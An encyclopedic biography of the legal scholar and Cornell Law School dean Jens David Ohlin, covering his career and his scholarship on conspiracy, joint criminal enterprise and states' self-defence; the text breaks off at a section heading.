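# Jens David Ohlin: career and work in criminal law and the laws of war

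## Career: from philosophy at Columbia to dean of Cornell Law School

Jens David Ohlin (born 1974) is an American legal scholar who writes on criminal law, international law and the laws of war. He holds a doctorate in philosophy and a law degree, both from Columbia University, and has taught since 2008 at Cornell Law School in Ithaca, New York. He became its seventeenth dean in July 2021 and began a second term in July 2026. Much of his scholarship is about who is responsible for violence that doesn't fit the usual case of one person harming another, as when many people take part in an atrocity, one state uses force against another, or a weapon picks its own target.

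Two bodies of law come up throughout that work. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the rules on how armed forces may fight, including whom they may attack and with what means. They bind both sides, whichever started the war. International criminal law is the law under which courts try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (the crime of launching an unlawful war). The two overlap because a war crime is a serious breach of the laws of war. But a commander has to apply the laws of war before and during an attack, often with poor information, while a judge in a criminal trial examines afterward what one defendant did and knew.

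Two courts in The Hague matter most for what follows. The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 to try crimes from the wars that broke up that country. Its judges had to explain how a politician or a general could be guilty of killings that other people carried out, sometimes far away, and much of the doctrine that Ohlin criticises began there. The tribunal closed at the end of 2017. The International Criminal Court (ICC) is permanent and was created by a treaty, the Rome Statute. It opened in 2002 and takes cases only where national courts cannot or will not prosecute. It has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest the people it charges.

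### Philosophy, then law

Ohlin studied philosophy at Skidmore College, a liberal arts college in upstate New York, and graduated magna cum laude in 1996 with honours in the subject. According to his profile in Justia's directory of lawyers, he was also editor-in-chief of the student newspaper and an assistant at *Salmagundi*, the college's humanities journal. He then did graduate work in philosophy at Columbia, where he received an MA in 1998, an MPhil in 2000 and a PhD in 2002, according to his entry in a directory of law deans.

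He stayed at Columbia for law school and received his JD, the American professional law degree, in 2005. The university named him a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an academic honour, and he served as a Notes Editor of the student-run *Columbia Law Review*. Notes are the review's student articles, and Ohlin published one on the concept of the person in human rights law that took up philosophical questions from his doctorate.

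That first job was as an associate at Kaye Scholer, a New York law firm. He then returned to Columbia Law School as an Associate-in-Law, a fellowship for lawyers who want to become law professors. Fellows teach, usually legal research and writing, and spend the rest of their time producing the scholarship that hiring committees expect. Justia also lists a second period at Kaye Scholer, as a consultant. He appears to have done all of this in the three years between his law degree and his arrival at Cornell.

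### Professor at Cornell

Cornell appointed him assistant professor in July 2008, associate professor in July 2011 and full professor in July 2013. He wrote his first book, *Defending Humanity* (2008), with George Fletcher. It compares self-defence between states with self-defence in criminal law. In April 2011 he took part in a conference at the University of Pennsylvania where international lawyers, criminal lawyers, military lawyers and moral philosophers discussed targeted killing, a state's deliberate killing of a chosen individual who is not in its custody. Ohlin, Andrew Altman and Claire Finkelstein edited a volume of essays that followed in 2012. He and Finkelstein also edit an Oxford University Press series on ethics, national security and the rule of law, and he later co-edited collections on cyber war and, with Duncan Hollis, on foreign election interference. He wrote *Necessity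 in International Law* (2016) with Larry May.

Judges and litigants at the ICTY, the ICC and the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia had cited Ohlin's work by February 2012, according to his biography in Opinio Juris' *Jens Ohlin Guest-Blogging*. The biography does not show how much the citations influenced any judgment. At that time, Ohlin was also in a working group in The Hague that was drafting a code of general rules for international criminal procedure.

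The later biography in Opinio Juris, *Jens David Ohlin*, lists casebooks on criminal law, criminal procedure and international law, in editions from 2018 and 2019. It also lists *The Assault on International Law* (2015), on why states should obey international law, and a book on foreign election interference that was due in 2020. This range is unusual because American law schools tend to treat domestic criminal law and international law as separate specialities. Ohlin carries concepts from one into the other in nearly everything he has published.

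### LieberCode and Opinio Juris

In 2011 Ohlin started his own blog, LieberCode, named after the rules of war that the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in 1863. Opinio Juris linked to it in a post titled *Welcome to the Blogosphere, LieberCode!* Early entries were about the ICC's dealings with Libya, whether citizenship should matter in targeted killing, and *Latif*, a Guantánamo case about how far a court should trust government intelligence reports.

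Ohlin also wrote for Opinio Juris, a bigger platform that the legal scholars Peggy McGuinness, Chris Borgen and Julian Ku founded in 2004. It describes itself as the first blog for informed discussion of international law. He was a guest blogger there for two weeks in February 2012, when he often reposted his work from LieberCode, and for another two weeks in July 2014, when *Welcome to Guest Blogger Jens David Ohlin* announced his return. He became a permanent contributor in September 2014.

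Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, introduced Ohlin as a new member of Opinio Juris. He called Ohlin one of the most important scholars of his generation in both the laws of war and international criminal law, and wrote that very few people in those fields were "so uniformly respected by both the left and the right". A month earlier, Kenneth Anderson (2014), a law professor at American University, had recommended Ohlin's guest posts to readers of the national security site Lawfare in *Jens Ohlin Is Guest-Blogging at Opinio Juris*. Anderson singled out Ohlin's training in both philosophy and law, and wrote that Ohlin "manages to surprise me on a regular basis". Both were introducing a friend, so some generosity is to be expected, but Heller's praise carries a little more weight because he admitted learning from Ohlin's work "perhaps especially" when he disagreed with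 it.

The posts covered a wide range of military matters and tribunals. Ohlin wrote many of them within hours of a speech, a judgment or an airstrike. When the ICC delivered its first verdict in March 2012, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga for using child soldiers, Ohlin remarked that it had "only" taken ten years. He noted that most reporters were paying attention to the crime because a viral video about another warlord, Joseph Kony, had just made child soldiers a popular cause. In June 2015 Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, attended a conference in South Africa despite an ICC arrest warrant, which the court had no police to enforce. A South African court ordered that he stay in the country, but the government appears to have let him leave. Ohlin, who said he was not one to get hysterical over ICC news, thought this might be a tipping point, though perhaps not the one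 the court's detractors had in mind.

Many of Ohlin's other posts were about American military action. In September 2014 the United States extended its airstrikes against the Islamic State from Iraq into Syria. Ohlin thought the right to use force in Iraq was legally uncontroversial because the Iraqi government had consented, but that the United States would need a "sophisticated legal argument" for entering Syria. A later post dealt with the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. The Pentagon's report showed that the aircrew had attacked the wrong building, and Ohlin found the picture "pretty damning". Such mistakes are hard to deal with under criminal law, where liability normally depends on what the attacker meant to do. The same difficulty had come up in a 2012 debate about drone strikes that had reportedly killed civilians, in which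 Ohlin argued that the issue depended on intent.

A longer contribution from before he joined the masthead shows his reasoning better than the news posts do. Ian Henderson and Bryan Cavanagh had written about soldiers who claim self-defence during a war, and Ohlin agreed with them that such claims are confused. Lawful combatants have the "privilege of combatancy", which makes it lawful for them to kill enemy soldiers when this would otherwise be murder. Self-defence is a justification, which is needed only when there is a wrong to justify. A soldier who kills a legitimate target has done no wrong, so he doesn't need it. Self-defence in war therefore matters mainly to people without the privilege, such as a civilian whom an enemy soldier unlawfully attacks.

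He then applied the argument to the difficult case of a civilian who is about to die as collateral damage in an army's attack on a nearby military target. May the civilian shoot the attacking soldier? Criminal law ordinarily allows self-defence only against an unlawful attack, and the laws of war make this attack lawful as long as the expected harm to civilians is not disproportionate to the value of the target. The civilian's right to shoot back would therefore depend on a correct estimate of that harm, based on what the attacker could know beforehand rather than what was visible from the ground. Ohlin said he could not fathom "a greater conceptual riddle" and thought any court would find the case a nightmare. He left it unsolved and went on to question the textbook rule that the privilege has no place in civil wars, which he thought scholars repeated without asking whether it was always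 true.

A blog suits this sort of unfinished thinking, so Ohlin's posts may not reflect his settled position. In the 2012 discussion of the targeted killing volume, another contributor, Craig Martin, asked whether the United States could be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Sceptics argued that an international armed conflict needs states on both sides, that a non-international one must stay within a state's borders, and that a fight with a terrorist network is neither. Ohlin was suspicious of this argument because he saw no proof that the two categories cover every armed conflict, but he said his thinking was still evolving.

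Ohlin occasionally moved from commentary to advocacy. From 2014 he followed the case of Ali al-Bahlul, a Guantánamo detainee whom a military commission had convicted of conspiracy. Ohlin explained that the immediate issue was whether such a commission may try conspiracy as an offence in itself, without a completed crime. The appeals went on for years, and when a petition went to the US Supreme Court, Ohlin filed an *amicus* brief, a submission from someone not party to the case.

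His regular blogging ended in November 2017 with the ICTY's conviction and life sentence of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. He had become vice dean four months earlier, which may be why. He returned in October 2023 with a preliminary legal assessment of the Hamas attacks on Israel, which colleagues and students had requested. He later posted a tribute to the Dutch scholar Göran Sluiter, in which he wrote that he had "long ago stopped blogging".

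### The deanship

Administration gradually took up more of Ohlin's working life. He was director of faculty research from 2013 to 2015, associate dean for academic affairs from 2015 to 2017, and vice dean from 2017 until January 2021, when he succeeded Eduardo Peñalver as interim dean. He became permanent dean that July. In *Jens David Ohlin Is Dean of Cornell Law School* (2021), a notice from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, he called the job "a labor of love" and spoke of a school coming out of the pandemic after many changes in quick succession.

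Ohlin first drew national attention as dean over the law school rankings of the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. In November 2022 Yale announced that it would stop giving the magazine data, complaining that the rankings formula pushed schools to spend financial aid on applicants with high test scores instead of those who needed it. Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and others followed. By 1 December, according to ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings*, twelve schools were boycotting the rankings and three prominent ones had said they would stay: Chicago, Washington University and Cornell.

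Ohlin did not join the boycott, although he agreed with the boycotters about almost everything else. He told students that the rankings "distort academic decision-making", fail to capture the quality of a school and create perverse incentives. But he said *U.S. News* was a journalistic enterprise and did not need "anyone's permission, including mine, to publish a ranking". The magazine could also continue without the schools' help, because they already report test scores, acceptance rates and faculty numbers to the American Bar Association, which makes them public. Higher Ed Dive reported that Ohlin wanted a "searching" conversation about the role of rankings. He admitted that this would be difficult because people like to win competitions, even ones whose rules they reject. Chicago's dean, Thomas Miles, also stayed in the rankings, but because he saw a ranking as an opinion and thought a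 university should not try to suppress opinions.

Chris Williams, in Above the Law's *Giving Up on US News* (2022), saw "a major display of backbone" in Cornell's decision not to copy Yale and Harvard. The Chicago law professor Brian Leiter, whom TaxProf Blog quoted, found the statement so ambiguous that it was hard to tell whether Cornell was taking part in the rankings. Ohlin was right on the facts, since *U.S. News* said at once that it would rank every accredited school whether or not it cooperated. But a boycott is not necessarily pointless, because a dean could accept that the ranking will appear anyway and still decline to help produce it. UCLA's interim dean, who had raised the same worry about public data, withdrew the school within days. Cornell also had something to lose, since it was ranked number 12, its highest place in 14 years.

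The easiest achievement of Ohlin's deanship to check is the expansion of Cornell's loan repayment program for graduates in public service. American law students often graduate with six-figure debts, and many schools help repay the loans of those who take low-paid work, such as public defenders. Until 2024, Cornell covered the full repayments of these graduates if they earned up to $80,000 a year. From June 2024, it raised that limit to $120,000 and added partial help, for up to ten years, for those earning between $120,000 and $150,000. Above the Law, citing a Reuters report, noted that the highest limit until then had been $110,000, at Harvard and New York University. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Law Expands Public Service Loan Repayment Assistance Program* called the new scheme the most generous among the country's top 14 law schools.

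The higher limit helps a modest number of people, because most Cornell graduates join large firms at salaries of $200,000 or more. It also does little for new public defenders, whose salaries may start below $70,000 and who already qualified under the old limit. It helps people who stay in public service long enough for their pay to rise, which was the school's stated purpose.

In an open letter of 26 March 2025, Ohlin and 78 other law deans objected to the Trump administration's sanctions on four large law firms, Perkins Coie, Covington & Burling, Paul Weiss and Jenner & Block (Allard, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The administration had apparently imposed the sanctions because of the firms' clients and cases. The deans argued that the government should not punish lawyers for whom they represent unless it makes a specific finding that the representation was illegal or unethical. They said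 that doing so violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and undermines the Sixth, which guarantees criminal defendants a lawyer. They signed for themselves and not for their schools. Above the Law's *Law School Deans Denounce Trump's Attacks on Biglaw Firms as Unconstitutional* (2025) named Ohlin among the signers from elite schools. Only six deans from the top 20 schools signed, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *180 Law School Deans Stand Up for the Rule of Law* (2025).

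Cornell approved a second term for him as dean in March 2026. Besides the loan program, the university credits him with its entrepreneurship law center and with new faculty and courses in environmental law. This account comes from the employer that had just reappointed him, and it includes little about how students saw him.

Some of them were angry with him that same month. On 25 March the student chapter of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, hosted Amy Wax, a law professor whom the University of Pennsylvania had suspended over remarks about race and sex. About 20 people attended. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Law Federalist Society Hosting of ‘Racist’ UPenn Professor Faces Backlash* (2026), two university police officers were present, and the law school's dean of students warned the audience before the talk that disruption could lead to a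 notation on their records. The Native American Law Student Association condemned the visit. Other students objected that the public notice had gone out at 2 a.m. on the day of the talk. One of them alleged a double standard, saying that students had faced obstacles when organising events about Palestine. The chapter's presidents replied that they had followed the same process as for any other guest.

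Students mostly criticized Ohlin for his silence after the event. Three told The Cornell Daily Sun that he had contacted nobody, including the student groups most affected. One of them, Ola Eboda, called him "feckless" and accused him of caring chiefly about money for the school and his own advancement. Eboda was an angry critic, and the article does not include Ohlin's side because he did not respond to the paper's request for comment. In Above the Law's *Cornell Federalist Society Invites White Supremacy Speaker* (2026), Joe Patrice harshly criticized the invitation and the use of police and warnings at a talk where nobody had threatened violence, but he did not mention the dean. Ohlin may have kept quiet because he thought a dean should not pass judgment on the speakers students invite, or because he wanted to avoid a fight.

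## Persons, groups and shared guilt

Ohlin's doctoral dissertation, *Personal Identity Without Persons* (2002), is about what makes someone the same person over time. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, it starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A machine swaps the memories, beliefs and character traits between the brains of two people, A and B. Afterwards the person in B's body remembers A's past, behaves like A and thinks he is A. Most people conclude that A and B have swapped bodies.

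Williams then retold the same story from the point of view of one participant. A captor tells his prisoner that he will torture him tomorrow, but will first replace the prisoner's memories with someone else's. In Ninan's (2021) retelling of the case, in *Williams on the self and the future*, this gives the prisoner no reason to be less afraid. But if he is right to fear the pain, he must expect to be the person in his body tomorrow, whatever memories that person has. This conclusion is the opposite of the one drawn from the first version, although the procedure is the same.

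Ohlin called the conflicting intuitions psychologist and animalist. On the psychological view, a person goes where their memories and character go. Animalists hold that each of us is a living human animal and stays with that animal. The animalist label doesn't quite fit Williams, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who think we are material bodies, a position animalists reject. But on both the animalist and the material-body view, the prisoner stays where he was.

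Ohlin's dissertation criticises the traditional strategy of trying to settle the conflict with more thought experiments. Others shared his suspicion. Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler took Williams's puzzle to show that our judgements about such cases are unreliable, and Theodore Sider argued that there may be no fact about which theory is right. Ninan adds a case in which the prisoner will wake in a strange body with his memories intact, and the captor will then torture him. The prisoner fears this too. Ninan infers that imagining the procedure from the inside supports the view that identity is a further fact, independent of continuity of either body or mind. If so, Ohlin started from a misdescribed conflict, but his complaint about the method looks stronger, since a small change to the story again altered which theory it seems to support.

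### The word "person" in law

Ohlin applied a similar suspicion to legal argument in his 2005 student Note, *Is the concept of the person necessary for human rights?* Lawyers widely assume that only a person can claim a right. Ohlin thought that the varied use of the word *person* in debates about embryos, animals, corporations and nations had stretched it "to the breaking point". He argued that it combines three concepts: the biological human being; the rational agent, who can act for reasons; and unity of consciousness, the way in which experiences belong to a single mind. He thought legal reasoning would be more coherent if lawyers used whichever of these concepts they meant.

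An embryo is a living human organism, but it cannot reason and has no experiences to unify. On Ohlin's scheme, a court would ask which of these features the claimed right depends on. The embryo would qualify for a right to life that requires only a human organism, but not for one that requires consciousness. People on opposing sides of the abortion debate disagree about which of these the right requires, so the scheme clarifies their dispute without settling it. The scheme also doesn't easily explain where the law draws the line. Most jurists would agree that newborn children are natural persons and foetuses are not, according to *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, a chapter on legal personhood. But a newborn cannot reason either, and it's hard to believe that consciousness begins at delivery.

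The scheme works better for animals. A dog is not human and reasons only a little, but it has experiences. *Who are Law's Persons?* points out that killing a family pet is not murder, because the law does not count the animal as a person, although it may be damage to somebody's property. A ban on cruelty can rest on the dog's capacity to suffer, without a court having to decide whether the dog is a person. Legislators still argue over the word "person". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes an Idaho representative who warned her colleagues in 2022 of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Her proposal made Idaho the first state to enact a law on what cannot be a legal person.

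A corporation is neither human nor conscious, but it makes decisions and acts on them, so it may well be a rational agent. That would explain why it can sign contracts and pay damages yet has no claim against torture, but not why people may own it. *Who are Law's Persons?* observes that corporations trade as persons and are also bought and sold as property, whereas humans can supposedly only be persons. Freedom from ownership must therefore depend on something besides rational agency.

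Some lawyers would say that careful usage already avoids the problem Ohlin was solving. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who compared the legal use of "person" to calling wine "dry". Nobody expects dry wine to share the properties of dry solids. On this view, "person" in law is a technical term for anything to which the courts give rights and duties, and its meaning in philosophy is irrelevant. If so, calling something a person cannot be a reason for granting it a right. A judge has to find the reason elsewhere, perhaps in agency or consciousness, where Ohlin wanted judges to look.

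### Conspiracy and the group's intention

American federal law treats a criminal gang as a kind of partnership, even though a gang usually lacks the officers and charter that determine when a corporation has acted. The leading case is *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946). Walter and Daniel Pinkerton were brothers who dealt illegally in whiskey, evading federal tax. A jury convicted both of conspiracy, and also convicted Walter on nine counts of tax offences and Daniel on six. There was no evidence that Daniel had taken part in those offences or known of them, and he was in prison for other crimes when Walter committed some of them.

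The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Daniel's convictions. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a conspiracy is "a partnership in crime", which continues for each member until he acts to withdraw, and that the partners act for each other while it lasts. A conspirator is therefore guilty of crimes that another commits in furtherance of the conspiracy. Douglas excepted crimes outside the scope of the plan and those that nobody could reasonably foresee as a natural consequence of it. Justice Wiley Rutledge, dissenting, thought the Court had taken a rule about business partners from commercial law and applied it where guilt should remain personal. He objected that the Court had found Daniel guilty of two crimes when all he had done was agree with his brother.

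Ohlin called this the Pinkerton paradox in *Group Think* (2007), an article on conspiracy law. The agreement explains why Daniel was guilty of conspiracy. To convict him of the tax offences as well, a court has to attribute Walter's acts and intentions to him, and the comparison with a partnership assumes this attribution without justifying it. Douglas also reasoned that each conspirator instigates the crime. But instigators are already liable under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, and the prosecution had not charged Daniel with that.

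Ohlin argued that the most promising solution is the group's own intention to commit the crime. Lawyers had once spoken of a "group will", which later generations dismissed as bad metaphysics. Ohlin thought they had gone too far because groups matter to the law and are more than the sum of their members, though he did not claim that a group has a mind separate from theirs. He described a conspiracy as a set of overlapping agents, in which each member decides for himself and also forms part of a larger agent with its own plan. On this view, an act that carries out the plan belongs to every member.

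On this account, Daniel is guilty if Walter's deals carried out a business the brothers were running together. This is harder to say of deals Walter made while Daniel was in prison, unless a plan from years earlier was enough. The account also seems to justify less than the *Pinkerton* rule allows, because a group doesn't intend everything it could foresee. Many conspiracy prosecutions also involve little that resembles a group agent. Ingram (2025) argues that the law has become so broad that prosecutors regularly apply it to simple crimes without any elaborate plotting. A footnote in *Pinkerton* quotes senior federal judges who had already complained in 1925 that prosecutors were abusing the conspiracy statute.

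### Joint criminal enterprise

International tribunals face the same problem with many more people involved. They deal with it through modes of liability, which are rules on how a person must be connected to a crime to be guilty of it, for example as perpetrator or accomplice. The ICTY relied above all on joint criminal enterprise, its doctrine that those who share a criminal plan are liable for the crimes committed under it. In *Joint Criminal Confusion*, Ohlin (2009) noted that prosecutors there charged it in almost every indictment, and he quoted two other scholars who called it "the nuclear bomb of the international prosecutor's arsenal".

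The tribunal's Appeals Chamber set out the doctrine in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. In June 1992 Tadić went with an armed group into the village of Jaskići, where the men beat residents and took some of them away. Five villagers were dead when the attackers left. The trial judges acquitted him of the killings because they could not be sure that his group was responsible. The appeal judges found that the group's responsibility was the only reasonable inference, and convicted him although there was no evidence that he had shot anyone himself. They found that he had joined a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region, knew that it was likely to lead to killings and took that risk.

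The judges distinguished three forms of the doctrine. In the basic form, all the members intend the crime. The systemic form applies, in places such as concentration camps, to people who know of a system of ill-treatment and mean to further it. The extended form, which they used against Tadić, makes members liable for crimes outside the plan that are a foreseeable result of carrying it out.

In *Three Conceptual Problems with the Doctrine of Joint Criminal Enterprise* (2007), Ohlin argued that the judges had relied too heavily on cases from after the Second World War and paid too little attention to the wording of the tribunal's statute. His main objections were about guilt. He thought it wrong to convict people who contribute to a criminal group without intending to further its purpose. A mechanic who kept the group's trucks running and knew what they were for, but didn't care whether the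 plan succeeded, could raise this objection. Tadić could not, because he shared the aim of expelling non-Serbs.

Ohlin also opposed liability for the foreseeable crimes of other members, an issue that bears directly on Tadić's conviction. The argument for such liability is that a man who enters a village with an armed gang helps to create the danger that someone will be killed, and should answer for it if someone is. Ohlin objected that this makes a man who risked a killing guilty of the same crime as one who chose to kill. Helping to create that danger is a good reason to punish Tadić for something, but a weaker reason to convict him of murder.

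The article's remaining objection is that the doctrine treats every member of an enterprise as equally culpable. Tadić, who had run a café before the war, faced the same form of liability as a politician who planned the expulsions. In *Names, Labels, and Roses*, Ohlin recalled pressing this point several times on Antonio Cassese, the Italian judge most responsible for the doctrine. Cassese always replied that the trial judges could account for such differences at sentencing.

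### Joint control and joint intentions

The ICC's judges instead adopted the German scholar Claus Roxin's approach, under which a principal, unlike an accessory, controls the crime. He may do so alone, with a co-perpetrator, indirectly through an organised apparatus of power, or through a combination of these, according to the abstract of a later Ohlin article in International Law Reporter's *Ohlin* (2014). The joint-control test covers people who divide the work. Each must have a task so essential that he could frustrate the crime by refusing to do it.

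The Rome Statute also covers group crimes in Article 25(3)(d), which applies to anyone who "in any other way contributes" to one. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know that the group intends the crime, so the indifferent mechanic could be guilty. The drafters took the wording, with slight changes, from a treaty on terrorist bombings. Ohlin argued that one could not work out from this wording what contribution or state of mind was required, and that the provision might reach even further than the American conspiracy law the drafters had wanted to avoid. He called for an amendment.

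Cassese read the provision as covering outsiders who help a criminal group, and joint criminal enterprise as covering its members. Ohlin replied that the text doesn't mention outsiders. He also objected that although a conspirator has to belong to the group, it doesn't follow that an accomplice cannot, and prosecutors often charge gang members as accomplices. The dispute mattered because, if the provision covered only outsiders, the ICC might be free to import the whole *Tadić* doctrine through another part of the statute.

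By 2011 the control test had won many supporters, partly because it avoids the extended form of joint criminal enterprise. Ohlin (2011), in *Joint Intentions to Commit International Crimes*, considered it an overreaction. He argued that the members of a gang are answerable for each other because they have a joint intention to commit a crime as a group. Two friends have a joint intention to walk to the station if each intends that they go together and both know this, whereas two strangers who both plan to walk there at noon merely have similar intentions. Ohlin wanted the courts to keep joint criminal enterprise, base it on a proper account of joint intention and abolish the extended form, because the members do not jointly intend a crime outside their plan. Tadić would then have been guilty of the beatings and expulsions that his group had set out to commit, but guilty of the murders only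 if the group had also set out to kill.

Ohlin's theory, modelled on people who act together, is more convincing for a gang in a village than for a government. Defenders of indirect perpetration, in which a leader commits a crime through an organisation that he controls, point out that a minister and a camp guard may never meet or share a plan. The guard obeys, and if he refuses, somebody else takes his place. On their view, the minister's power over the organisation makes him a perpetrator, which Ohlin's theory seems to miss. Ohlin could answer that the leaders share a joint intention with each other, but he would still need to connect them to the guard.

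Ohlin's *Second-Order Linking Principles* (2012) addresses this difficulty in prosecutions of mass crimes, where prosecutors often have to connect leaders horizontally, to each other, and vertically, to the people who carry out the crimes. Suppose a general who controls an army makes a plan with a politician who controls a militia, and the militia then burns a village. The ICC can convict the general as an indirect co-perpetrator by combining his joint control with the politician and the politician's control of the militia, even though the general himself had no power over the militia. Ohlin argued that each doctrine may be sound on its own, but a court that combines them needs a further principle to justify doing so.

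The ICTY faced a similar problem when it came to place leaders in a separate enterprise from the soldiers, because it then had to explain why the soldiers' crimes were also the leaders'. In the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik, the appeal judges looked for evidence that a member of the enterprise had requested, ordered or encouraged the crime, or had otherwise used the outsider who committed it. These are sensible factors, but they don't establish how strong the connection has to be. In an abstract reproduced in International Law Reporter's *Ohlin* (2012), Ohlin wrote that a court which chooses co-perpetration abandons the common-law tradition of conspiracy, and that no approach represents all the world's legal cultures.

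### The exchange with James Stewart

James Stewart, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, proposed in 2012 to abolish modes of liability. Under his unitary theory, anyone who causally contributes to a crime with the state of mind that the crime itself requires is a perpetrator, and judges distinguish between mastermind and helper at sentencing. Ohlin opposed the theory "at an atomic level" in an online symposium on Opinio Juris, although he praised the rigour of Stewart's argument.

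Ohlin thought that Stewart was reviving Cassese's original doctrine, which had also put planners and low-level participants in the same category. Stewart denied this in *James Stewart Responds to Jens Ohlin*. His model was the Nuremberg trials, where judges convicted most defendants simply for being "concerned in" or "connected with" crimes. His theory would rule out the extended form of joint criminal enterprise because it requires every participant to have the state of mind required for the crime. Stewart was right on that point, and Ohlin, who had himself called for abolishing the extended form, disagreed with him less than he suggested.

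Ohlin also objected to leaving the difference between a mastermind and an accomplice to sentencing. By the same logic, he argued, separate crimes could be abolished too, and everyone convicted of "Atrocity". People would then no longer know in advance what they could be guilty of, and sentencing is already notoriously discretionary. Stewart called this Ohlin's best point and admitted that his own reply did not answer it. He thought that sentencing guidelines would limit the discretion, and that keeping the separate crimes while merging the forms of participation was a reasonable compromise.

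Ohlin and Stewart also disagreed about what the public learns from a conviction. Ohlin argued that using one label for everybody makes the accomplice look worse than he is and the mastermind look better. He conceded that most people, including most American lawyers, don't know what an "indirect co-perpetrator" is, but said that people don't understand the rule against perpetuities in property law either. Stewart replied that criminal law differs from property law because one of its purposes is to express condemnation, which fails if the audience cannot understand it. This is a good objection to the ICC's vocabulary, but not to the word "accomplice", which, as Ohlin said, most people take to mean something less than a mastermind.

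Stewart's main complaint was that Ohlin had ignored the substance of his article. In some legal systems, a person can be an accomplice through recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm without aiming to cause it. Genocide requires the purpose of destroying a group, so a court that convicts a reckless helper of genocide stigmatises him for a purpose he never had. Ohlin's defence of fair labels does not answer this objection, because "accomplice to genocide" would still be too harsh a label for that helper. His theory of joint intentions is a better answer, because it makes people liable for each other's crimes only when they share the intention to commit them. But it applies to members of a group, and the reckless helper may not be a member.

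### In the courts

International tribunals have cited Ohlin's work, but their main rulings since 2010 do not adopt his account of joint intentions. The Cambodian tribunal came closest to the result he wanted when it refused in 2010 to apply the extended form of joint criminal enterprise. It held that customary international law had not clearly included that form when the Khmer Rouge ruled in the 1970s, a reason unrelated to his argument about guilt. The ICTY kept using the doctrine and convicted Mladić under it in 2017. At the ICC, the appeal judges endorsed the control test in Lubanga's case in 2014. Earlier that year, the court had convicted another Congolese militia leader, Germain Katanga, under Article 25(3)(d). States had not amended that article as Ohlin had urged, but the judges dealt with part of the confusion themselves by requiring a significant contribution to the group's crime.

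## When states may use force and why they should obey international law

*Defending Humanity*, Ohlin's 2008 book with the Columbia criminal law theorist George Fletcher, applies criminal law to states. Columbia Law School's *Fletcher, Ohlin Offer Legal Argument For Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) presented the book as providing a legal basis for using force to protect people in other countries. Ohlin's casebooks for American law students cover both criminal and international law.

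### Self-defence between states

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence against an armed attack until the Council has acted. The article doesn't define self-defence, so Fletcher and Ohlin looked to domestic criminal law, which has detailed rules on when one person may injure another to stop an attack.

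*Defending Humanity* starts from Kant's idea that law secures equal freedom for everyone. An attacker violates both the victim's rights and the legal order that protects everyone else, so anyone may resist him, including a passer-by. According to Greenawalt (2010), in *Review of Defending Humanity*, the attack must be overt, unlawful and imminent, and the response must be necessary, proportional and knowingly or intentionally defensive. A state therefore may not bomb a rival because it may become dangerous one day, or in revenge for an attack that has ended.

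Fletcher and Ohlin thought that a state may defend another from attack without being asked, just as a passer-by may stop an assault. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had held in 1986 that a state under attack will normally request help before others defend it. They disagreed, citing the French text of the UN Charter, which has the same authority as the English. It uses the term *légitime défense*, which in French criminal law includes defending others, whether or not they ask for it.

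They then extended the right from states to nations. They argued that the Charter recognises the self-determination of peoples, and that an "inherent" right must be older than the Charter and so cannot belong only to UN members. On this view, other states could defend the Albanians of Kosovo against their own government in 1999, just as they had defended Kuwait against Iraq. Under the orthodox reading of Article 51, the intervention was illegal because the Security Council had not authorised it.

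The French text is a weak foundation for this argument. France asked for broader powers in 1945 and did not get them, and the book *Defending Humanity* itself says the wider term survived because the delegates paid too little attention to the translation. Begby (2009), in a review of the same title, concluded that the book had found an inconsistency in the Charter, which is hardly a compelling premise for a doctrine of intervention. White (2009), an international lawyer, added that the book had no evidence that the French government had ever read Article 51 that way.

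Greenawalt also questioned the moral basis for protecting nations rather than people. In *States of War*, Binder (2009) gave the example of Pol Pot's regime, which killed up to a third of Cambodia's population. Because ethnic hatred was not the motive, the book's theory would not have allowed a rescue. Binder also made the most damaging objection to the book, which is that a passer-by's right to use force fills a gap until the police arrive, but there is no police force to step in between states. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council organised no force of its own and left the fighting to the United States and its allies. It neither endorsed nor condemned the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003. Without an authority to decide who the aggressor is, allies may join in on both sides, each claiming to defend the victim.

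Fletcher and Ohlin had anticipated part of this. They called the lack of an international police force "a facile point", because courts can still decide questions of international law. That may show that international law is law, but not that a right designed for emergencies suits a world of permanent emergency. Binder still saw some merit in a general right of intervention, on the realistic ground that powerful states already more or less exercise one.

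The comparison with criminal law works better when a state makes a mistake. Criminal lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act right, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but spares the person blame. Fletcher and Ohlin argued that a justification depends on the actual facts, so the United States was not justified in invading Iraq over a threat that did not exist. It might have had an excuse if its belief was reasonable and it had not been negligent in gathering intelligence. Even then, Iraq could lawfully fight back, because an excused attack is still wrongful.

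They also imagined a Polish farmer who fires on German soldiers during the invasion of 1939. Because he belongs to no organised army, they concluded that he commits a crime unless he is Jewish and defending his own life. Binder objected that this would make the French Resistance murderers. The laws of war also protect more fighters than the book's conclusion suggests. They give a soldier's immunity to people who rise together against an invader, and to some resistance movements that in practice act for the state, as Chehtman (2025) notes in *Combatant Privilege in Asymmetrical Warfare*.

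### Necessity and the militant who could be captured

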